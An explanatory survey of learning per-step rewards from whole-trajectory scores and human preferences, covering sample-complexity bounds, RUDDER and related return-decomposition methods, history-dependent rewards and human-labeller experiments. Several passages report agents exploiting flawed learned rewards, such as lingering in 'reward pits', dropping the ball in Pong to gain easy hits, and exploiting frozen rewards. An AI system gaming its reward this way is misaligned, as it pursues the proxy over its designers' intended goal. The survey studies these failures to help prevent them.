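Ren and Xie prove that the policy's expected return falls short of the best by at most about

H² √( C(π*) / n )

ignoring constants and logarithms, where π* is the best policy. A loss of at most ε therefore takes about H⁴ C(π*) / ε² trajectories. Only the best policy needs good coverage, so the data may miss any number of bad ones. In the yard, three runs without mud would no longer be a problem for a policy that stays on the road.

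The theorem assumes that the permitted reward functions include the true one, that the permitted critics can represent the values that arise during training, and that each round finds the exact minimum. If the critics can represent those values only approximately, the bound has extra terms that more data doesn't remove.

### Horizon and label noise

Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies H⁴ by 10,000. With C = 2 and all constants set to 1, keeping the loss to 1 point takes 20,000 trajectories at H = 10 and 200 million at H = 100. But 1 point is a stricter target in the long task, where it is a hundredth of the maximum return rather than a tenth. If the allowed loss is a tenth of the maximum in both tasks, the long task needs 2 million trajectories, a hundred times as many as the short one.

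Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent in general. Their hard case is a chain of *H* steps with two actions at each. One action is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the better action varies from step to step. The actions don't affect the next state, and the behaviour policy chooses at random, so C is 2. The label is either 0 or *H*, with probabilities that make its average equal the true return.

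Changing one action shifts the probability of the higher label by Δ/H, and detecting such a shift takes about (H/Δ)² labels. An agent that can't detect it picks the wrong action at many steps and loses about HΔ in total. This loss equals ε when Δ is about ε/H, and detecting the shift then takes about H⁴/ε² labelled trajectories.

For comparison, Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for data with a reward at every step, and describe the extra factor of *H* as the price of compressing *H* rewards into one label. The comparison is between the worst cases of two settings, which need not occur in the same environment. On the chain itself, simple estimates give a different picture:

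| Record of each run on the chain | Trajectories for a loss of ε, up to constants |
|---|---|
| A random reward of 0 or 1 at every step | H²/ε² |
| Only the sum of those rewards | H³/ε² |
| One random label, 0 or H | H⁴/ε² |
| The exact expected return | H + 1, for any ε |

Reporting only the sum multiplies the number of trajectories needed by *H*, and the all-or-nothing label multiplies it by *H* again. With exact returns, the chain is an ordinary regression with *H* + 1 unknowns, which *H* + 1 independent runs can solve. The fourth power therefore comes partly from noise in the label. Consistent scores on a fine scale would require far fewer trajectories than the labels in the hard case.

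### The same method with preferences

For preferences, the algorithm replaces the squared error with the Bradley–Terry cross-entropy and otherwise stays the same. Ren and Xie obtain the same H²√(C/n) term, multiplied by a constant that depends on the labeller. This "constant" hides a lot. It multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1 + 1/α, where

1/α = (2/β²)(e^(βH) + 2 + e^(−βH))

For a labeller with β = 1, 1/α is about 44,000 at H = 10 and nearly a billion at H = 20. If β shrinks as H grows so that βH stays constant, 1/α still grows as H². In both cases, the bound for preferences worsens faster with the horizon than the bound for scores.

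The reason is that near-certain choices, like those of a perfect labeller, reveal little about how much two returns differ. Jia and colleagues find a similar exponential factor and regard it as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. But the formula assumes that every pair is as uninformative as possible, with returns of 0 and *H*. Pairs with similar returns are much more informative, and a data set can contain mostly such pairs.

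### When every step must succeed

So far, better steps have always raised the score or the chance of a good label. But in some tasks, such as proving a theorem, one invalid step makes the whole attempt fail. Ren and Xie model such tasks with another chain of two-action steps. Only one action at each step is right, and a run counts as a success only if all *H* actions are right. The agent's aim is also to maximise the chance of success.

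The behaviour policy again chooses at random, so C is 2. But a run with 19 right actions out of 20 gets the same label as a run with none. Each failure rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible action sequences at H = 20. If its data contain no success, a learner can do little better than guess among the remaining sequences.

Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories must grow in proportion to 2^H. With 2^(H−2) or fewer, any learner falls short of the best success rate by at least 12.5 percentage points on average in some environment of this kind. At H = 20, that threshold is 262,144 trajectories, and that many random runs would include a success only about 22% of the time. A million random runs would still have more than a one-in-three chance of including no success.

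If each step were labelled, one run would be enough, because a wrong action reveals that the other is right. If the label counted the right actions, regression would also solve the problem quickly. The problem is hard because an all-or-nothing label is combined with random data. If the behaviour policy got each step right 90% of the time, 12% of its runs would succeed, and the first success would show the right action at every step.

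Ren and Xie identify easier cases with a coefficient that compares how much candidate step rewards differ with how much those differences change outcomes. In the random chain, two candidate rewards that disagree about one step give different labels for only two of the 2^H sequences, so the coefficient is at least 2^(H−1). When this coefficient and a similar one for the critic are moderate, a version of OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories. The logistic labels of Chatterji and colleagues also avoid the problem, because each improvement in a run slightly raises its chance of passing.

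### What the bounds predict about neural networks

The lower bounds prove that hard environments exist, but not how common they are. Even for hard environments, the bounds are a more reliable guide to how the number of labelled trajectories grows than to the number itself. With the constants in Ren and Xie's proof, the H⁴ theorem never establishes a loss above H/8192, or about 0.012% of the maximum return. A tighter proof might raise that figure, but an engineer can't use the existing one to work out how many trajectories to label.

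The upper bounds are also too loose for this purpose. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^16,000,000 reward functions, so log M in the bound of Jia and colleagues is about 11 million. The bound then gives no guarantee with fewer than roughly 11 million runs, even at H = 1. Experiments use far fewer labels and can still succeed, because real rewards often depend on a few regularities that a network can learn, such as road being better than grass everywhere, whereas in the hard chains no step gives any information about another.

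Training a network also breaks the assumption of an exact minimum, because gradient descent may not find the critic with the lowest value estimate among those that fit the data. A method designed to be pessimistic may therefore still overrate the mud. In some offline benchmarks, however, caution built into the training method produces a good agent even when the reward is wrong.

The theory shows what to check before trusting a frozen reward: how long the runs are, how noisy the labels are, whether they reflect partial success, and whether the data include the states and actions a good policy would use. The last is hard to measure with camera images because almost every state is new, so the coverage ratio is nearly useless.

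## Simulated experiments: rebuilding per-step rewards and training agents on them

The bounds are too loose to predict how well a neural network will do, so researchers run simulations. They give a program only the total score of each run, compare the per-step rewards it recovers with the real ones, and measure how well an agent does after training on the recovered rewards.

Much of this work concerns return decomposition, in which a model predicts a run's score as a sum of contributions from its steps, and the agent receives those contributions as rewards. Researchers usually use it to speed up learning when the score arrives late. In bowling, for example, the final score doesn't show which of the player's movements earned it.

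### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) explains why late rewards slow an agent's learning. Many algorithms pass an estimate of future reward back from each step to the one before, and the number of updates they need can grow exponentially with the delay. Other algorithms average the scores of complete runs, but chance events throughout the rest of a run also affect its score.

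The remedy is to reward each step for the change it makes to the expected result. If Q(s, a) is the expected final score after action *a* in state *s*, the ideal reward for step *t* is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The agent then expects no further reward later, on average, so it can choose between actions by their immediate rewards alone.

Nobody knows Q in advance, so RUDDER estimates it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. After every step the LSTM predicts the final score, and the change in the prediction becomes the reward. Suppose the predictions after the four steps of a delivery are 5, 8, 8 and 4, and the real score is 6. The rewards are then 5, 3, 0 and −4, and the agent receives a correction of 2 at the end, which brings the total to 6.

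The correction ensures that every run keeps its real total, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policy stays the same even when the predictions are wrong. If the LSTM overrated mud, the delivery robot would earn points for driving through it and lose them again at the end of the run. But this protection requires a real score for every run the agent trains on, which an agent training on a frozen reward doesn't have.

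The LSTM could also predict well but give credit to the wrong step. If the last state of a game displays the score, the network can base its prediction on that state alone, which assigns the whole reward to the last step. RUDDER discourages this by feeding the network the differences between successive states. For video games, the input is the change in pixels from one frame to the next, together with the current frame.

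In one small test, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect its reward. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. The agent learned the better opening significantly faster with RUDDER than with the other methods, which included several forms of potential shaping.

The results on 52 Atari video games were less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm with and without RUDDER. The final score was higher with RUDDER on 29 games and lower on 23. Tossing a coin for each game would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The gains were largest in games with long delays such as *Bowling*, where the LSTM gave credit to the movements that steer the ball. Where rewards arrive promptly, the LSTM takes extra training time and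 can add spurious rewards.

### Sampling a few steps from each run

The squared-error loss for scores needs the model's reward for every step of a run before it can use the run's single label. This is expensive in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard walking and running tasks last up to 1,000 steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, predict the score *v* from a random sample of K of the run's T steps and scale the result up:

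( v − (T/K) Σ r̂(s, a) )², summed over the sampled steps

The scaled sum is correct on average but varies with the sample. Averaged over all samples, the loss equals the ordinary squared error plus a penalty:

T² × (variance of the learned rewards within the run) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty favours rewards that are spread evenly across steps. For example, the two-step trip through the gate scored 10. With K = 1, step rewards of 0 and 10 predict a score of 0 or 20, depending on which step is sampled, so the squared error is 100 either way. Rewards of 4 and 6 predict 8 or 12, with a squared error of 4, and rewards of 5 and 5 have no error. All three pairs add up to 10, so the total score can't distinguish them, and the penalty favours the most even pair.

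The same preference distorts the fit even when the scores determine the rewards. With K = 1 and runs of equal length, the best fit gives each step the average score of the runs that contain it, divided by T. A harmless step that often occurs in low-scoring runs therefore gets a low reward. At K = 64 and T = 1,000, the penalty has about 1.5% of its weight at K = 1, and at K = T it is zero.

To test the method, Ren and colleagues withheld the usual rewards of the MuJoCo tasks and gave the agent their sum at the last step. With K = 64, their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than both RUDDER and a method that spreads the score evenly over the run. A version that removes the penalty by subtracting an estimate of it from the loss did worse in most tasks, so the preference for even rewards seems to have helped overall, despite the distortion it introduces.

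The agent's newest runs, each with an exact score, are continually added to the training data, so they can correct the learned reward when it overrates a state. The good results therefore show that the method works with continuous labelling, which is an easier test than training on a frozen reward.

### Linking the rewards of similar steps

A robot in mid-stride is in nearly the same state as it was a moment earlier, and its rewards at the two moments are usually close. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, gave each step's reward its own probability distribution and chose the parameters that made the observed scores most likely. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, then linked the steps with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called the kernel sets how strongly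 the values at two inputs correlate. With their main kernel, the correlation falls off with the squared distance *d*² between two steps, measured over states and actions together:

correlation = exp( −d² / 2ℓ² )

where ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. The program learns ℓ along with the rewards.

The program calculates a target for each step by subtracting the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the run's score. If a two-step run scores 10 and the model predicts 3 and 5, the targets are 5 and 7. Both are 2 above the predictions because the predicted total, 8, is 2 below the score. In any run, the difference between target and prediction is the same for every step, and it equals the error in the predicted total.

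The kernel therefore changes how much weight each step gets in the update. If two steps have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with a third, and there is no noise, each of the two gets 53% of the third's weight. Without the kernel, a robot that stood still for 50 steps would contribute 50 full-weight copies of almost the same evidence. If no steps correlate and there is no noise, the method reduces to the ordinary squared-error fit.

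Xiao and Yu report faster learning and better final policies than earlier redistribution methods on several MuJoCo tasks. Their method needs a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the run's length, so they update the reward model only once every few runs.

### Fitting on segments and training on single steps

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) traces poor policies to a mismatch between how a program fits step values and how it uses them. The program fits the values using only their sums over segments (clips of a fixed number of steps), and many different sets of step values can give the same sum. But training the policy requires a value for each step.

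PAWS learns each action's advantage over a reference policy, not a reward. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the sum of advantages in place of the return. The policy then learns by imitating the recorded segments, and each segment's influence is

w(τ) = exp( A(τ) / λ )

where A(τ) is the segment's total advantage and λ controls how strongly training concentrates on the best segments. With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a segment with a total of 0. Every action in the segment gets that weight, so it doesn't matter how the model divided the 2 points among the steps.

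The main test used ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening doors and pressing buttons. The recorded segments came from four policies of different skill, and an expert policy supplied the simulated preferences. Taranovic and colleagues compared PAWS with a version that weights each action by its own fitted advantage. They used two kinds of network, a simple one and a transformer, which reads a segment as a whole.

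| Average success rate over ten tasks | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-segment weights, simple network | 51% | 78% |
| Whole-segment weights, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Single-step weights, simple network | 40% | 67% |
| Single-step weights, transformer | 44% | 63% |

Two further tests point to segment length as the cause. In one, single-step training got much worse as the labels covered longer segments, mostly between lengths of 1 and 16, while PAWS stayed far more stable. In the other, the advantage function always came from 64-step segments, and only the segment length in the policy update varied. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step updates to 64.3% with 8-step updates.

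Ordinary reinforcement learning should suffer less from this mismatch, because the agent adds up the rewards that follow an action. The total is 10 whether the trip through the gate earns rewards of 0 and 10 or of 4 and 6, but a method that weights each action by its own value would treat the first step very differently in the two cases. This agrees with the results for the Preference Transformer, an earlier method that runs offline reinforcement learning on fitted step values. With 500 preferences, it reached 73.5%, much closer to PAWS than the single-step versions were.

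The data also favoured PAWS because each segment came from one policy, so its actions were of similar quality and weighting them equally did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when a segment mixes good and bad actions.

### Rewards that depend on history

All these methods can fail if the score depends on something that the state doesn't record. In the delivery example, the model couldn't distinguish a robot with a parcel from one without. Early and colleagues let the reward depend on a hidden state *h*, a summary of whatever matters from the past:

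G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the hidden state *h* after each step. For the delivery robot, *h* starts at 0 and δ changes it to 1 when the robot picks up the parcel. The learning program has to work out R, δ and the starting value of *h* from the scores alone. Rewards of this kind are called non-Markovian because the current state and action don't determine them.

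The hidden state may be a fact about the world that the labeller can see, like the parcel, or something about the labeller. People looking back on an experience tend to give extra weight to its best or worst moment and to its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. To predict holiday ratings, a model would therefore have to track the best day so far. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should exploit this bias, for instance by planning one excellent day and a good last day, or correct for it.

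The definition requires that the hidden state not affect what happens next in the environment. If a heavy parcel slowed the robot down, the problem would fall outside the definition.

### Trajectories as bags of steps

This problem has the same form as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program gets labels for groups of items (called bags) but not for the items themselves (called instances). Here the trajectory is the bag, the return is its label, each step is an instance, and the step rewards are the missing instance labels. The simplest methods in that field ignore the order of the instances. They would not work here, because picking up the parcel counts only if it happens before the delivery. Early and colleagues therefore build on methods that use an LSTM.

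The experiments compare four architectures. All four first convert each state and action into a list of features, and all minimise the squared error on the return.

The baseline is a memoryless model, which computes each step's reward from that step's features alone and adds up the rewards. This is the standard assumption in reward learning.

The difference model, which already existed, runs an LSTM over the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its final memory state. It doesn't produce per-step rewards, so Early and colleagues predict a return after each step and use the differences between consecutive predictions as rewards, as RUDDER does. Unlike RUDDER's LSTM, this one trains only on the prediction at the end of the trajectory, so the loss does not ensure that its earlier predictions are sensible.

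The first new design, the summing model, computes a reward from the LSTM's memory after every step and adds up these rewards to predict the return, so training adjusts the rewards directly. But the memory has to hold both the relevant history and everything about the current step.

The skip-connection model passes the current step's features directly to the part of the network that computes the reward, so the memory does not have to carry them and can be used for information from earlier steps.

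In all three models with memory, the memory held two numbers. Early and colleagues knew from the design of their tasks that two were enough, and a small memory is easy to plot. With a real labeller, nobody would know the right size in advance.

### Five tasks with something missing from the state

In the first four tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and sees only its own position. In the fifth, it flies a simulated spacecraft for up to 500 steps and sees its position, speed, angle and ground contact.

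| Task | How the agent earns reward | What the state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone costs 1 point during the first 50 steps and earns 1 point afterwards | The time |
| Moving | Each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right earns 1 point | Where the zone is |
| Key | Each step in the treasure zone earns 1 point, but only after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
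| Charger | Each step in the treasure zone earns the current charge, which rises by 0.02 per step in a charging zone, up to 1 | The charge |
| Lunar Lander | The craft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover | Time spent on the pad so far |

A program simulated the labels by computing exact returns, which contain more information than a person's comparisons or rough grades.

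The choice of trajectories also made the problem easier. For each of the first four tasks, the program generated runs with random actions and kept 5,000 that covered a wide range of outcomes. In the Key task, for example, up to half could be runs in which the agent found the key and then the treasure. Selecting runs this way requires knowing which events matter. Random actions almost never land a spacecraft, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander runs came from agents trained on the true reward. The reward model therefore learned about hovering from agents that had already been rewarded for it.

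### Errors in returns and in rewards

The Key task shows how the four architectures compare. The figures are mean squared errors on runs that were not used for fitting.

| Model | Error in the return | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Difference | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Summing | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Skip-connection | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The memoryless model is typically wrong about the return by 2.8 points (the square root of 7.76), and the skip-connection model by 0.6.

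The difference model predicts returns best, but its reward error is ten times that of the skip-connection model and nearly as high as that of the memoryless one. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in a preliminary test, where each step turns a dial and then earns the dial's reading times some value. There, the summing model had slightly lower error than the skip-connection model on returns (0.111 against 0.121) but slightly higher error on rewards (0.026 against 0.022). In practice, only the error on returns can be measured, and choosing between the two models on that basis would have meant choosing the one with less accurate rewards both times.

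The Lunar Lander errors come from the best five of ten models for each architecture, which Early and colleagues chose by their error on step rewards. That choice requires the true reward, but most of the failures would have been visible without it. Many training runs got stuck at a squared return error of about 2.1, with returns measured in hundreds of points, so their predictions were typically off by about 145 points. The stuck models gave many steps a negative reward and made up for it with excessive positive rewards elsewhere. All the true rewards in this task are positive, and the researchers had already used that knowledge to discourage negative predictions.

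### Training agents on the recovered rewards

The agents trained on a frozen reward. Their state included the LSTM's memory, because a reward that depends on a key is hard to pursue for an agent that can't tell whether it has one. As a check, Early and colleagues gave some agents the true reward but no hidden state, and these agents did poorly.

Of the three models with memory, the skip-connection model produced the best agents. Their true returns came closest to those of agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden state, and exceeded them in Timer and Lunar Lander.

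In Lunar Lander, the researchers also split the true return into its parts. Agents trained with each of the three models learned to land and collected the maximum of 49 points for staying on the pad, though those with the difference model took much longer. Agents with the skip-connection model then earned up to about 200 points for hovering, at 1 point per step, while agents with the other two models almost never earned any, even though the difference model had predicted returns best in this task too.

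In the Key task, when an agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there, the skip-connection model's memory gradually drifted into the region that represented having the key, and the model began to give reward. Early and colleagues suspect that their selection of runs caused this. They had made sure that many runs reached the treasure with the key, but not that many reached it without. Long waits in the treasure zone therefore nearly always occurred in runs where the agent had the key. As in the mud problem, the data had a gap, but this one lies in a combination of place and history, so a map of the places visited would not reveal it. Early and colleagues suggest collecting a fourth category of runs to fill it.

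To imitate careless labelling, they also swapped the labels of some runs at random, which keeps the overall distribution of scores the same, and refitted the models. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to change before the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. The exception was the reward error in Timer, where positive and negative rewards mix and noise had an erratic effect.

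The noise test measured only prediction errors, not how agents perform after training on rewards learned from noisy labels. It covered only the first four tasks, with three repeats. Random swaps are also a milder error than a labeller consistently overlooking the same thing.

### When a learned reward trains a better agent than the true one

No policy can get a higher true return than the best policy for the true reward. So if a learned reward produces a better agent than the true reward, training on the true reward must not have found the best policy. Each Lunar Lander agent trained for 800 runs, and those trained on the learned reward made better use of them, especially in learning to hover.

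A plot of the learned reward suggests why. The true reward for being in the hover zone is uniform, but the learned reward is higher in the top half, where an agent whose actions are partly random is less likely to drop out of the bottom. The learned reward also has small penalties near the edges of the map, where flying too far ends the run, and a funnel of moderate reward between the pad and the hover zone that may guide the agent upwards. The true reward already included a small bonus for approaching the right height slowly and steadily, but the learned reward's stronger guidance apparently helped.

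These hints probably come from the data. If most runs that climbed away from the pad went on to hover, climbing predicted a high score, and the fit could assign part of that score to climbing.

Such errors help only within limits. Potential shaping can't change the best policy, but a funnel like this one isn't guaranteed to be potential shaping. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the hover zone and 0.3 in the funnel. The agent then flies through the funnel and settles in the zone. If the funnel gave 1.2 per step, the agent would stay in the funnel instead of moving on to hover in the zone.

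The learned memory may also have helped the agents. It sharply separated the states before and after the 50 steps on the pad, which may have been easier for an agent to use than a plain count of steps. The effects of the learned reward and the learned memory can't be separated in this experiment, because the same model supplied both. Training one group of agents on the true reward with the learned memory, and another on the learned reward with the true count, would separate them.

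*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* reports similar results from using a Gaussian process to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones in a grid world and eight Atari games. In seven of these nine environments, agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the true immediate rewards.

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the task and had it write code that turns each state and action into a few relevant features. A second network then learned step rewards from these features by the usual squared-error fit to the scores. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the 376 numbers in the state have an average correlation of 0.20 with the true reward. The language model's code reduced them to five or six features with an average correlation of 0.49.

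Agents trained on these rewards matched or beat agents trained on the true step rewards in some tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute this to useful factors that the true reward leaves out, such as the humanoid's stability. But the fit can give stability a positive weight only if stable runs tend to score higher, so rewarding stability probably helps by favoring actions that raise the score later, much as the funnel did.

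Much of the information in these rewards came from the language model, not the labels. In one test, Qu and colleagues removed the second network and added up the features, using the scores only to decide whether each feature counted for or against the agent. Agents trained on this sum still did better than agents that received only the final score.

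## Experiments with human labellers

In most of the simulations so far, a program computed the labels from the true reward, but people misread clips, disagree with one another and sometimes judge something other than the reward the experimenters have in mind. A review of work from 2012 to 2024, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

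### Comparing short clips

Christiano and colleagues ran the experiment that brought the method to deep neural networks. Their labellers, mostly contractors who didn't know the algorithm, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. They picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. Meanwhile, the agent kept training, new clips came from its latest behaviour, and a program kept refitting the reward.

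Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length at which the time per judgment grew in proportion to the length of the clip. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. At the chosen length, they took three to five seconds per pair. When the researchers tried single frames instead of clips on the robotics tasks, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result.

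People also make mistakes unrelated to how similar the clips are. The fit therefore assumes a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of each choice between 5% and 95%. A single wrong label then adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Without this allowance, a wrong label on a pair whose predicted returns differ by 10 would add 10, and reducing that loss would distort many other rewards.

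The researchers trained agents on human labels, on simulated labels and on the true reward, and evaluated every agent by the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient.

The seven Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 comparisons per game, which took about five hours. On most games, agents trained on these human labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on 5,500 simulated labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and irregular working hours, which bunched the labels in a narrow range of situations. In *Qbert*, where the player hops on blocks to change their colour,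 the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are too confusing to judge.

In two cases human labels did better than simulated ones. For a walking robot called Ant, labellers were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guided the agent better than a similar bonus in the true reward. In the driving game *Enduro*, the player has to pass other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

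All these comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the labellers had instructions to look first at how far its centre moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties. For the Atari games, they played for five minutes before labelling. The experiments therefore test whether people can communicate a goal that somebody has already put into words.

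Some goals had no reward function to compare with, so the team could judge the results only by watching them. In less than an hour, for example, members of the team used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper to do backflips.

The timing of the labels mattered too. In a test with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the agent trained on a fixed reward. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

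### Demonstrations and labelling errors

If an agent never reaches the interesting parts of a game, its clips give a labeller little to judge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore had each agent imitate an expert's play before it trained on a learned reward. The expert recorded three to nine runs of each of nine games. Contractors then gave up to 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours of work at 750 comparisons an hour.

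The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In *Qbert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 simulated labels outperformed an agent with 6,800 simulated labels and no demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare and hard to find, an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations hurt in *Enduro* because the expert played much worse than the agent could.

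With demonstrations, human labels did about as well as simulated ones in most games, including *Qbert*. They did better in *Beamrider*, a shooting game, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. Again, each human result comes from one run.

The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs (340 to 680 of the full 6,800). To find out how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to simulated labels. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but harmed performance considerably in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most clips of that game contain no points, so only a few comparisons are informative, and a few hundred wrong labels can probably outweigh them.

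Random errors therefore explain little of what went wrong in *Breakout* and *Pong*. In both games the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball sometimes increased the learned reward, because the game then restarted with an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labellers penalised deaths, which did not lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive.

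Other inaccuracies did no harm. In *Qbert*, the reward learned from people did not distinguish clips in which the agent covered one block from clips in which it covered two. But over 1,000 steps, the total learned reward still matched the total true reward well, and the agent's score depends on reward over long periods. Agents also did not persistently exploit the learned rewards as long as new labels kept arriving, although some did once the researchers stopped updating the reward.

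### How encouragement becomes a trap

In games that require exploration, a labeller can often see where the agent should go next, and the contractors tried to guide it there. Ibarz and colleagues analysed the labels and found a preference for clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Instead of encouraging exploration, the labels created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

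For example, suppose a labeller wants the delivery robot to find the gate, and so prefers any clip that shows it there. The fitted reward might then give 4 points for every step at the gate. Unlike with potential shaping, the robot keeps earning points while it stays and loses none when it leaves. Three steps of waiting at the gate earn 12 points, more than the 10 points for a delivery, so the robot waits as long as it can.

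Short clips make the mistake hard to notice, because a labeller who sees less than two seconds at a time can't tell whether the robot is arriving at the gate for the first time or has been going in and out of it for an hour.

Encouragement helped in Ant and *Enduro*, perhaps because the agent could earn it without giving up anything else. A robot that stands upright can still run, and a car that keeps gaining on others will eventually pass them. But in *Pong*, the agent could get an extra hit by losing a point. To avoid creating such conflicts, a labeller would have to foresee them for policies that the agent hasn't yet learned.

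### What people compare

A flawed model of the labeller underlies these failures. The standard fit assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip and ignore everything else. Christiano and colleagues tried to make this true by telling labellers to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, and Ibarz and colleagues gave the same instruction. But someone who prefers a clip because the player has just saved the ball is also thinking about what will happen next. The fit has no term for what happens after the clip, so it attributes that future value to hitting the ball.

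Knox and colleagues tested their own proposal, that people judge clips by regret. (This is the regret of a single clip, not the total loss during online learning.) When outcomes are certain, it is

regret = V*(start) − [G + V*(end)]

where G is the return within the clip and V* is the best return obtainable from a state onwards. The chance of preferring one clip is then a logistic function of how much lower its regret is.

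Suppose a van loses 1 point for each step on the road and earns 50 for the step that reaches its destination. From five steps away, the best obtainable return is 46. If the van drives two steps towards the destination, it loses 2 points and can still earn 48, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. If it drives two steps away, it loses 2 points and can then earn 44, so the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip of the van driving towards its destination.

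Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. It had the same rewards for road and destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and smaller rewards and penalties for coins, brick surfaces and roadblocks. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and explained the rewards to them as amounts of money. Each person played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing participants who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

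They first gave both models the true reward and measured how well each predicted the choices. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out pairs was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret did better, but neither model predicted the choices well, since a model could get a loss of 0.57 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 57%. Ties account for part of the high losses, because any model's loss on a tie is at least 0.69.

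A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (or worsened less) between start and end. The rank correlation was at least 0.3, so people were using information that the standard model leaves out.

The researchers used each model to learn rewards from the human preferences, then computed the best policy for each learned reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's policies were almost always slightly better. With between 18 and 91 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. In this small task, using the wrong model of the labeller mainly increased the number of labels needed.

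But that result makes summed reward look better than it is. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it, and without that batch its policies did worse than random actions. It also did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for a constant in the reward that comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine.

A practical disadvantage of the regret model is that computing a clip's regret under a candidate reward requires the best obtainable return under that reward, and the candidate changes throughout the fit. Knox and colleagues approximated this return from a stored set of policies, which works for a small grid and a linear reward but is harder for a robot with dozens of joints.

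*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines what happens if people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages over the best policy. The program therefore learns these advantages and treats them as rewards. If it learned them exactly, the best policy would stay the same.

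The undetermined constant can spoil this. In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If the fit adds 2 to the advantage of every step, these become 2 and 0. A van that shuttles back and forth then earns 2 points every two steps for as long as the run lasts, whereas arriving would end the run and stop the points.

Researchers can try to make labellers' judgements fit the preference model rather than change the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores three ways: showing labellers the quantity the model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question.

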